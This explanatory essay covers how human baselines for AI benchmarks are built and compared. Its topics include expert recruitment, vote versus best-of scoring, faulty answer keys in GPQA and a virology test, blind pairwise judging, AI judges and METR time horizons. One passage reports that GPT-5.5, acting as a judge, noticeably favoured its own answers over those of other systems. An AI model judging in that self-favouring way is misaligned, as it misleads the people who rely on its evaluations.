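In most tests of language models, researchers compute the human score from the answers of people they recruited, whereas Kasparov's matches against computers had one known human player. Two careful teams could compute quite different human scores for the same test.

### Who takes the test

Researchers first decide which population the human score should represent, such as practising virologists or adults in general. They then reach some of those people, and some of those they reach agree to take part. The leading experts in a field usually have good jobs and little need for extra income, so the volunteers may be more junior than the field as a whole. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the pandemic-prevention group SecureBio describes how it built a virology test. It says that such a project is hard to explain in a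 cold email, and that talking to dozens of virologists at a conference generated much more interest.

Screening also changes who is in the expert group. Researchers can screen by credentials, which show training but not skill at the test questions. They can also give applicants a trial and keep the best, but this raises the human score, which then no longer represents a typical member of the profession.

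Experts also need questions from their own specialism. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark that asks for predictions of experimental results in biology, chemistry and physics, matched the people in its human baseline to questions in their own subfields. It reports that 74.4% of them had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had only bachelor's degrees, percentages that fit a group of 39 people. By contrast, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) discusses a human baseline for climate science that came from three non-experts. It adds that even specialists might do badly on the task, but results from three non-experts can't show whether they would.

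Dropout can affect the human score as much as recruitment does. Suppose 20 experts start a long test. The 12 who finish average 70%, and the 8 who give up average 40% up to the point where they stop. The human score is 70% if only the finishers are counted and 58% if everyone is.

For these reasons, *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for a description of the baseliners, which must include their number and qualifications. For experts, it must also give their fields and their education or professional experience.

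### Average, vote or best of five

The same answers from the same people can produce different human scores, depending on how the score is calculated. Suppose five people answer a two-choice question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right.

| How researchers combine the answers | Calculation | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 0.6 | 60% |
| Majority vote | Chance that at least three of five are right | 68% |
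| Any one success counts | 1 − 0.4⁵ | 99% |

An AI system that scores 65% would be better than the average person, worse than the panel and far worse than the "best of five". The "best of five" score of 99% is realistic only if somebody can tell which answer is right, as is also true when an AI system makes repeated attempts.

Some researchers instead report the total score of their best expert. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five people will average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 72%. The best of 20 people would average about 79%. The best expert's score therefore tends to rise as researchers recruit more people, so it means little without the number tested. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, takes the best of at least two experts' attempts at each task.

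Voting helps only when experts are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If each of five experts had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 32% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would be no more accurate than one expert's answer.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an extreme example. Fifteen experts predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a web page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 cases. A vote among people who are guessing wouldn't have helped anyway, but these experts weren't guessing independently. The correlation between their answers, ρ, was 0.54. A standard formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated opinions are worth is

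*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

For 15 experts this gives just under two. Their agreement would have looked like strong evidence to anyone who didn't know the real results.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people online for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Across eight sets of questions, individuals averaged 43.5% and majority votes of up to three people reached 49.9%, both well below the 68.9% of the model GPT-5-mini. On one of the eight, a deception-detection task called Hidden Agenda, whether humans beat the model depended on which human score was used. Individuals scored 77.8%, the model 81.7% and the majority vote 83.3%. The task had only 60 questions, so the majority vote beat the model by a single question.

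The model's answer in that study was the most common of 20 responses. Machine scores also depend on how they are calculated, sometimes more than human scores do. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model o1 solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics exam with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when software chose from 1,000 answers. An average human score should be compared with the 74% figure.

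### The superhuman scores of 2023

An earlier wave of superhuman claims shows how such choices can add up. By 2023, programs had passed the human scores on several tests of language understanding, including six of the ten tasks in a collection called SuperGLUE. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, investigated where the human scores had come from. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

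Most of the people tested were online workers. Six of the tasks paid $23.75 an hour, but one paid only $3.60, and the pay for another was unknown. For one task, workers practised on 20 examples and had to get at least 65% right. For the six best-paid tasks, only workers who did at least as well as the median in a practice round could continue. The human score was usually based on a majority vote, but for a task about word meanings it was the average of four people's scores.

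People also often answered only a small part of the test. On a set of yes/no questions, the human score of 89% came from 100 questions, while the programs answered all 3,245. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%. One of the leading programs scored 92.4%, so its lead could easily have been due to chance.

The most damaging finding is that some answer keys are wrong. One passage explains that shower gel cleans hair about as well as shampoo, yet according to the key, washing your hair with it is bad. In another task, "Mass of the object" is a correct answer and "The object's mass" is an incorrect one. A careful reader loses marks on such questions, while a program trained on thousands of examples by the same question writers can learn their habits and get the marks without understanding the passage.

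Declerck and colleagues gave six of the word-meaning questions to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen, and most participants disagreed with the answer key on three of them. Six questions are too few to estimate how common the problem was, but Declerck and colleagues also cite Nangia and Bowman's larger analysis of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which five annotators all agreed, the comparison moved in the humans' favour by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the programs scored lower on these clearer questions than on the full test.

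The argument about pay is weaker. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low wages may have lowered the human scores. This is plausible, but programs led on three of the six best-paid tasks and on three of the other four. That difference is far too small to show an effect of pay, especially since the tasks were so different.

Some of the choices had helped the humans, because screening and voting raised their scores above what a typical worker would have got alone. Declerck and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence couldn't support a claim that the programs were superhuman or a claim that people were still ahead. Their critique covers programs trained on each task's own examples, so it has little bearing on how good today's general models are.

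### GPQA and its several expert scores

GPQA used much better qualified people. It paid experts almost $100 an hour on average to write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and had two other experts in the same field attempt each question. Skilled people from outside the field also tried them, with web access, and spent more than half an hour per question on average. These non-experts scored 34%, not far above the 25% they would get by guessing, so the questions require specialist knowledge.

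The experts' score of 65% measures the questions as well as the experts, because when an expert disagrees with the key, either could be wrong. The developers read through the disagreements and found that in 25% of them the expert had explicitly described making a mistake. Counting these cases as support for the key gives

65% + 25% × 35% ≈ 74%

The 74% figure is closer to an estimate of the share of questions with a sound answer than to a score anyone achieved. People easily misread it. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, describes it as the experts' score after leaving out flawed questions. Up to 26% of the questions the developers collected could be faulty, though many of those are probably sound questions on which the expert didn't notice their own mistake.

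Most AI companies now use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A question qualified only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. The original experts would score close to 100% on Diamond because their answers decided which questions went in, so a meaningful human score has to come from new people.

In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond questions and found that o1 outperformed them, scoring 77.3% with one attempt per question. Romero and colleagues put experts at about 70% on Diamond, and OpenAI has since given 70% as the expert baseline for GPQA. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, lists 65%, which is the experts' score on the full GPQA collection. Choosing 65% or 70% no longer affects whether the best model beats the experts, since GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with 96.3%.

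### What a faulty answer key does to each side

Suppose an expert gives the true answer to a share *a* of the questions, and the key is wrong for a share *e*. On the questions with a wrong key, she happens to choose the wrong answer that the key wants with probability *g*. Her score will be

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *g*

If she knows 80% of the answers, 10% of the keys are wrong and *g* is 5%, she scores 72.5%. A model that also knows 80% but has picked up the question writers' typical misconceptions might have a *g* of 60%, and would score 78%. The model would appear to be 5.5 points better, though the two are equally good at science. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a fault that lowers a model's score instead, in which automatic marking rejects a correct answer because of its format.

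The size of this effect depends on how many keys are wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had 20 new validators, 17 of them with PhDs, work through Diamond questions and solutions, and marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question writers. If those are the only bad ones, faulty keys can lower an expert's score on Diamond by at most 3.5 points. New experts miss about 30% of the questions, so they must lose most of their marks because the science is difficult. Astra's 96.3% also amounts to about seven wrong answers. These may not be the same seven questions, but a score that high leaves little room to rank the best models on Diamond.

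### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio defined expertise more narrowly. The questions in its Virology Capabilities Test are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next, and often include an image. The 68 virologists who contributed questions averaged almost six years of graduate-level research experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. After both steps, 322 of the more than 500 questions remained.

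Virologists in the human baseline chose their own areas of expertise, answered only questions from those areas, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, but the two scores aren't quite comparable because the virologists answered different selections of questions. SecureBio also scored o3 on each virologist's selection, where it did better than 94% of them. This comparison is better, and it sets a high standard for the model because the virologists would probably have scored lower outside their specialisms.

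Surprisingly, specialists got less than a quarter of the questions right in their own areas. One reason may be that several virologists agreed on each answer and had time to review and edit it, while each test-taker worked alone. Troubleshooting also depends on habits that can differ between laboratories, so an expert whose method works well in her own lab would lose the mark if the reviewers preferred another.

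SecureBio similarly concludes that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying the expert consensus, while leading models are surprisingly good at it. This claim is narrower than saying that models are better virologists, but it is still worrying for safety, because the consensus of several specialists is exactly what a novice with a failed experiment would want.

Faulty answer keys could also play a part. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI systems consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and began to wonder how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Errors in the key would lower the models' scores too, so they don't necessarily exaggerate the models' lead. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found signs of the same problem elsewhere, as models' scores on several biology tests levelled off well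 below 100%. One way to check the virology test's key would be to have new specialists discuss the disputed questions and see how often they end up agreeing with it.

SecureBio's figures for a related test, on human pathogens that could be used as weapons, need the same care. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the models tested scored between 48.3% and 61%, against a human reference of 31%. That reference is an above-median score among biologists who answered questions from their own fields, while the models answered the whole test. This difference probably doesn't explain a gap of at least 17 points, but scoring the models on the questions the biologists selected would show whether it does.

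### Educated adults or the whole world

Experts in a single field, such as virologists, are the wrong reference group for claims about general intelligence. Two proposals from 2026 replace them with a much broader population, in different ways.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan, developed at Google DeepMind, that divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A large, demographically representative sample of adults would take the same unpublished tests as the AI system, with the same instructions and access to tools. Everyone in the sample would have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States), because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people learn at school. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

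A system that beats the median in all ten faculties would do something most people could not. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. They are related, so the number would be higher. A sample of a thousand adults is also too small to represent the top of the range well, since it includes only about ten people in the top 1% and probably no leading mathematician. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a system in the 99th percentile everywhere would need further scrutiny.

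Romero and colleagues want to use the world's population as the reference, through the logarithmic scale described earlier. To extrapolate from existing test results, they give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and ask it to estimate the success rate for another population.

The method was tested by giving models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to estimate the full group's known success rate. On reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own rates were off by about 7. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The adjustment lowered the correlation with the true rates, from about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates to about 0.5 to 0.7 for the models' estimates.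 Estimating results for the whole world is harder still, because it includes many people unlike anyone in the data.

The scale also needs work, because the same level doesn't yet mean the same rarity for every ability. Romero and colleagues had expected each level to be about ten times rarer than the one below, but they estimate about five times for knowledge and 32 times for handling large volumes of material. At those rates, roughly one person in 130 would reach level 3 for knowledge, and one in 33,000 for volume.

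The right group depends on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable human reference |
|---|---|
| The system thinks about as well as an ordinary educated adult | A representative sample who take the same tests |
| A task is so hard that only one person in 10,000 could do it | A whole-population scale, once someone has validated it at that level |
| The system gives advice as good as a virologist's | Virologists, on questions from their own specialisms |
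| The system is better than any human | The best people available, with time to prepare |

For now, the representative sample is better supported because its scores come from actual people. The whole-population scale could be more useful for comparing old benchmarks, since it needs no new human testing, but a language model estimates its numbers.

### Small samples and individual scores

Because experts are expensive, many baselines use only a few. Suppose experts' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the experts a researcher recruits average 60%.

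| Number of experts | 95% interval for the average expert |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% to 79% |
| 20 | 53% to 67% |
| 80 | 57% to 63% |

A model that scores 70% is clearly above the average expert if the researcher tested 20 people, but not if she tested five. Giving the same five people more questions wouldn't solve the problem, because it would measure their ability more precisely without showing how typical they are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers calculate how many people they need before they start.

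Claims about percentiles need even more experts. A model that beats 19 of 20 experts is ahead of 95% of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts it would beat extends down to 75%.

An average also doesn't show how much the experts differ. Suppose one group of five people scores 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, and another scores 30%, 40%, 50%, 85% and 95%. Both groups average 60%. A model that scores 65% beats everyone in the first group but is far behind the two best people in the second, and an employer or a safety official would want to know which situation applies.

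Declerck and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish each person's answers, along with how they recruited, trained and paid the participants. People in a small field might recognise a participant from a detailed profile, so researchers may have to remove names and describe experience in broad categories. Readers can use the individual answers to calculate the average, the vote and the best score. Anyone who later finds a faulty question can remove it from both the human and the machine scores.

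## Judging open-ended work without knowing who did it

Many tasks have no answer key. If an expert and an AI system each explain a point of law or review a research paper, somebody has to judge the two pieces. A judge who knows that a machine wrote one of them may mark it up or down for that reason. The usual remedy is blind pairwise comparison, in which graders see the two pieces side by side, without names, and choose the better one.

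Comparing answers can be easier than scoring them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, describes a test in which practising attorneys graded answers to 30 tasks, written at three levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they gave marks with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. However, the weaker answers in this test were worse in every respect. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is good for detecting those differences.

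### How to run a blind comparison

1. Match the assignments. Both sides get the same task, the same source material and the same target length.
2. Remove identifying marks. Someone who won't be grading deletes the names and puts both pieces in the same format.
3. Randomise the order, because some graders favour whichever answer they see first. An AI judge can grade each pair twice, once in each order.
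4. Give each pair to several graders who work separately, so that the organisers can measure how often they agree.
5. Decide in advance how to count ties.
6. Report the win rate with its confidence interval. For a win rate *w* from *n* independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly *w* ± 1.96 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*). A 75% win rate from 100 comparisons gives an interval from about 67% to 83%.

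The rule for ties can change a result more than anything else on this list. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use what they remember about a user, the model GPT-6 Pro compared a new method with an old one on 400 pairs of replies. It rated the new method better in 146 pairs, the old one better in 85, and the remaining 169 as ties.

| How ties count | Result for the new method |
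|---|---|
| As losses | 36.5% |
| As half a win | 57.6% |
| Not at all | 63.2% |
| As successes ("at least as good") | 78.8% |

A second AI judge, Fable 5.1, compared the same pairs and preferred the new method in 64.4% of those it didn't call a tie, almost the same as the first judge's figure. With ties included, Fable 5.1's figure was 50.8% and the first judge's was 36.5%, because Fable 5.1 called only half as many ties.

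Some organisers forbid ties, which gets more information out of each comparison. But graders who see no real difference still have to choose, and they may do so for a trivial reason such as length.

### Sixteen law professors

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this kind. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools, who all taught contract law from the same textbook, wrote questions that a student might ask after class. The researchers, based at Stanford, chose 40 of these questions. Some were about a particular case or doctrine, while others were about policy or how the law would apply to invented facts.

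Each professor answered ten questions that somebody else had written. Two of Google's AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could look things up in the textbook. The professors then graded pairs of unsigned answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They weren't allowed to call a tie.

Graders preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. The AI did almost as well on invented cases as on existing ones, so memorised law doesn't fully explain its performance. The best professor won 51% of comparisons with the AI systems, and the weakest won 3%. On average, graders flagged 12.1% of the human answers and 3.5% of the AI's as harmful to learning.

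### How much are 2,918 comparisons worth?

The study is usually reported as having nearly 3,000 comparisons. The exact number is 2,918, but in some of those both answers came from AI, so the 75% figure is based on fewer comparisons.

More importantly, the comparisons aren't independent. A pollster who asked 16 people 180 questions each wouldn't claim to have surveyed 2,900 people. A professor who likes short answers will tend to choose the shorter one every time, so her verdicts partly repeat the same opinion. The formula for correlated expert votes in the previous section applies here too. Each professor made about 182 comparisons. If the correlation between two verdicts by the same professor is only 0.05, her 182 are worth

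182 / (1 + 181 × 0.05) ≈ 18

independent ones, and all 16 professors together provide about 290. The interval around 75% then widens from ±1.6 points to ±5.

The human answers have the same problem, because they also came from just 16 professors. Their win rates ran from 3% to 51%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 14 points. With that much variation, the average for another 16 professors could easily be 7 points higher or lower. Recruiting more graders wouldn't help, since they would be grading the same professors' answers.

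The AI's lead is still far too large to be an accident of which graders took part. All 16 preferred the AI overall, and the grader who chose it least often did so 56% of the time. If each grader counts as one observation, the exact 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 16 starts at 79%, so at least about four in five professors like these would probably prefer the AI's answers.

The findings apply only to professors like those who took part. The researchers invited 60 professors, and 16 took part. Those 16 were more likely to teach at one of the 14 most prestigious schools (38%, compared with 22% of everyone invited). They may also have been more interested in AI than their colleagues, and no calculation from their answers can correct for that.

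### Reviews of research papers

Law professors graded the answers in that study, but an AI model did most of the judging in a later one. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 134 expert reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed each paper, once with the same instructions as the experts and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

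King and Worthington then collected two quite different sets of verdicts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) and *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) give the details.

| | AI judge | Former journal editors |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | GPT-5.5, made by a different company | Three people |
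| How many pairs | 134, each in both orders | Ten per editor |
| Had they read the manuscript? | Only in a later check | No |
| AI review preferred | 132 pairs | 26 of 30 judgments |
| Human review preferred | None | 4 of 30 judgments |

In the remaining two pairs, GPT-5.5's preference depended on the order of the reviews. When it also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

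The AI judge's near-unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all 134 reflect one judge's preferences. The editors' verdicts are better evidence of what experts think, but there are only 30. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from 69% to 96%. They weren't independent, since each editor made ten and one chose the AI every time.

The Chinese news site Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) reports that the editors agreed with each other 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time. It treats this as a sign that they had more in common with the AI judge than with each other. But GPT-5.5 almost always chose Claude's review, so the 87% is just the rate at which the editors chose it (26 out of 30). A judge that always picked Claude's review without reading anything would have agreed with them as often. The 80% isn't very informative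 either, because two editors who each choose Claude's review 87% of the time would agree on 77% of pairs by chance.

The same problem arises when an AI judge replaces human graders. If experts prefer the AI's work in 75% of pairs, a judge that always prefers the AI's work will agree with them 75% of the time. The evaluator should therefore separately check how often the AI judge agrees with the experts on pairs where they preferred the human's work.

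### How far can AI judges be trusted?

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of AI answers to medical questions in their own specialties. The answers came from four AI systems, three of which then judged the same pairs. The study included no human-written answers.

The AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 noticeably favored its own answers, and its overall rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the doctors' (−0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement). Combining several AI judges still gave a correlation of about zero.

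GPT-5.5 couldn't favour its own work in the peer-review study, because it was choosing between reviews by Claude and reviews by people. But Feng and colleagues also found that their AI judges reported more lopsided margins than the doctors did. The same may be true in the peer-review study, which would fit with GPT-5.5 never preferring a human review when the editors sometimes did.

AI judges can also be too generous. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked three AI systems' written answers to a Polish legal exam, using the official criteria and a correct analysis. It gave them 85, 88 and 90 points, all higher than the human examiners' marks. GPT-4o is an old model and three answers is a very small sample, but the test is easy to repeat with a newer model.

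Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge more cautiously. They first checked that the model, Llama-4 Maverick, could predict the professors' majority verdicts about as well as the professor who most often agreed with the majority. They then used it to rank more AI systems, making 42,652 extra comparisons according to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*. These comparisons are useful for evaluating AI systems cheaply, but they don't add any professors' opinions to those of the original 16.

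### Other explanations for the preference

A longer answer can seem better just because of its length, as with the long messages in the persuasion experiment. Length can sway doctors too. In Feng and colleagues' data, they favored every system on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two.

In the law study, Salinas and colleagues asked the AI for 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed more nuance. They based that range on the sample answers professors had submitted with their questions, not on the quick answers the AI was competing against, so the lengths may not have matched well. Longer answers won more often. The researchers then predicted each result from length and other features of the writing, such as readability and confident phrasing, and the AI won more often than predicted. Length therefore probably doesn't fully explain the AI's wins, though the prediction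 covers only the features they measured.

The evidence against a length effect is stronger for the peer reviews, at least for the AI judge. Sina reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI's review in all 44 pairs where the reviews were of similar length.

Graders may still recognise a writer's style after names are removed. Salinas and colleagues evened out the formatting but left in typical chatbot habits, such as praising the question, because professors often did this too. Some graders may well have known which answers came from AI. This could have hurt the AI as easily as helped it, depending on what they thought of chatbots. The former editors had less reason to look for such signs because, as Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, they didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI model.

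Organisers can test whether graders recognised the AI's work by asking them, after they have judged the last pair, to guess who wrote what. Asking earlier would encourage graders to look for clues. If graders who guessed wrong preferred the AI about as often as those who guessed right, recognition probably didn't affect their judgements much.

King and Worthington tested the effect of style by having Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own manner, without changing the arguments, and giving the new versions to GPT-5.5. Sina reports that none of the rewritten reviews won and that their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. So GPT-5.5 wasn't simply favoring prose that sounded like AI.

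Two models from different companies may also share a preference about content, such as for reviews that comment on every aspect of the paper, and rewriting the sentences won't change which aspects a review covers. GPT-5.5 rated reviews in up to seven areas, and the experts did worst on figures and tables, averaging 2.95 compared with Claude's 7.57. Many of the experts hadn't mentioned the figures. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a graph may sensibly say nothing about it, but loses marks for that here.

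The sociologist Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that an AI model had also drawn up the areas, and that nobody compared them with areas chosen by people. The objection is reasonable for the ratings, but it doesn't affect the editors' overall choices. He also passes on the criticism that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. For that reason, and because they hadn't read the manuscripts, they could judge how useful a review seemed but often not whether it was right.

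A separate audit tested the accuracy of the experts' reviews and of those Claude had written without tools. A model checked statements from both against the manuscripts and found 152 errors in 956 checks of the experts' statements (15.9%) and 57 in 1,039 checks of Claude's (5.5%). A typical error was complaining that a paper lacked a test it contained. According to Sina, people rechecked 90 of the model's decisions and disagreed with three, all of which had unfairly counted against Claude. The audit is the study's best evidence that Claude's reviews were accurate as well as pleasant to read.

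The last possible explanation is that the humans didn't try very hard. The law professors were supposed to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. These conditions are similar to answering a student's question in a corridor, but they are a poor test of how well a professor can explain contract law. The professors also had little reason to polish an unsigned answer. A follow-up could give half of them an hour per question and a bonus for every comparison they win.

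This objection is much weaker for the peer reviews. rapidPeer told its experts to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half, paid them well, and offered the prospect of more work if they did a good job. Most authors rated the reviews highly. Access to tools was less equal. According to Sina, the AI won every comparison on coverage of earlier research when it could search the web, but only 62% of them when it couldn't. Experts working at their own desks could presumably have searched too, so either version is defensible if researchers report which one they used.

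### Preferred isn't the same as acceptable

A forced choice produces a winner even when both answers are bad, so a win rate doesn't measure how often the work is usable. Suppose a client gives the same 100 jobs to a freelancer and an AI system. The freelancer's work is always usable. The AI's work is usable and more attractive than the freelancer's on 60 jobs, but useless on the other 40. Graders would prefer the AI's work 60% of the time, but a client who hired the AI for that reason would get 40 useless deliveries.

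GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, reduces this problem by comparing the AI's work with work produced by an experienced professional. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the tasks. Because this figure counts ties in the AI's favour, a model that won 40% of the comparisons and tied 8% would get the same 48% score as one that won 8% and tied 40%.

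The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring what a client wants to know. It gives AI agents freelance projects that somebody paid a professional to do, and graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

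Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the gap between 48% and 2.5% in the same year probably comes more from the tasks than from the grading. Writing a good report is easier than delivering a complete project in which every file opens and all the parts fit together.

The rise to 41.3% in 13 months is large, but a client would still have to reject the best agent's work on almost six in ten such projects. The index may make people look too reliable because it uses work that professionals had completed and been paid for, leaving out freelancers who missed the deadline or whose client refused to pay.

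Work that has been accepted can still fail in use. A client may be happy with a building plan until the builder tries to follow it. Nyarko, who led the law study, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how AI tools can best help students learn is still an open question. Similarly, King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI's reviews.

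### Rare errors that cost a lot

An AI system can win most comparisons, make fewer mistakes than an expert and still be the more expensive choice. Suppose the system and the expert each answer 1,000 contract questions for a company. A minor error costs $50 to fix, and a serious one, such as a wrong deadline for a claim, costs $20,000.

| | Expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Small slips | 100 | 20 |
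| Serious errors | 1 | 5 |
| Total cost of errors | $25,000 | $101,000 |

Graders would probably prefer the AI because it made 25 mistakes and the expert made 101, but the AI's mistakes cost four times as much. Graders can also prefer an answer that contains a serious error, because a wrong deadline doesn't look wrong in a clear and confident answer. Rubrics help only partly, and *SoK* warns that they don't catch every fundamental error.

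The harm flags in the law study are an improvement, and they favoured the AI, but they don't distinguish a slightly confusing explanation from one that would make a student fail an exam. Similarly, the audit of the peer reviews counted false statements without weighing how serious they were, and it couldn't count cases where a review failed to mention a fatal flaw in the paper.

Graders should therefore record more than which answer they prefer. For each answer, they should note

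- whether it would be acceptable without changes;
- every error they find, and how much harm it would do;
- whether the person receiving the answer would be likely to notice the error;
- anything essential that is missing.

Someone with the time and the reference books should also check the facts, because graders comparing two answers quickly will miss plausible mistakes.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated every criticism in human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals on whether it was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. All three AI reviewers did better on significance than both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated human reviewer. Yet when whole reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the highest-rated human on only 48.6% of papers, according to CMU (Carnegie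 Mellon University). A single overall verdict would have hidden the AI reviewers' strength on significance, and it can also hide a serious weakness.

Finding rare errors also takes many different answers. The AI system in the table makes a serious error in one answer out of 200, so a sample of 40 answers would have an 82% chance of containing no serious errors. Having 16 people grade those 40 answers thousands of times wouldn't help. As a rule of thumb, if careful checkers find no serious errors in *n* different answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 7.5% for 40 answers. To be reasonably sure that serious errors occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000, checkers would need to find none in about 3,000 different answers.

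## Human baselines in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters want to know what AI systems will be able to do in two or five years, but a score against experts describes one system on one date. Many forecasters therefore measure a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, a scale with no upper limit.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted how far AI would get in software engineering that year. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, could do about half of the tasks that take a human engineer five hours. This task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth might have been faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus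 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts felt much too conservative.

Both of her inputs, the five hours and the doubling time, depend on how long human engineers take. If those times are wrong, the forecast may be off by a few months or by much more, depending on the kind of error.

### From human times to a time horizon

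Cotra's figures are time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes half the time, and they came from METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. Skilled contractors attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks while METR times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length.
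2. Each AI agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

In the version of the formula that METR gives, rearranged slightly, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

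1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 70% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 30% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes.

The agent is usually several times faster than a person, so it finishes a two-hour task in less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of this length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

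METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which forecasters use to extend the trend.

### Whose time counts

The human times depend on several choices, and a different choice would often have been reasonable.

| METR's choice | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|
| Only successful human attempts count | Counting failures would make tasks longer |
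| The geometric mean combines the times | The arithmetic mean would be about 25% longer |
| Contractors are skilled but new to the project | People who know the project would be much faster |
| Experts or METR staff estimate times that nobody measured | Measured times could be longer or shorter |

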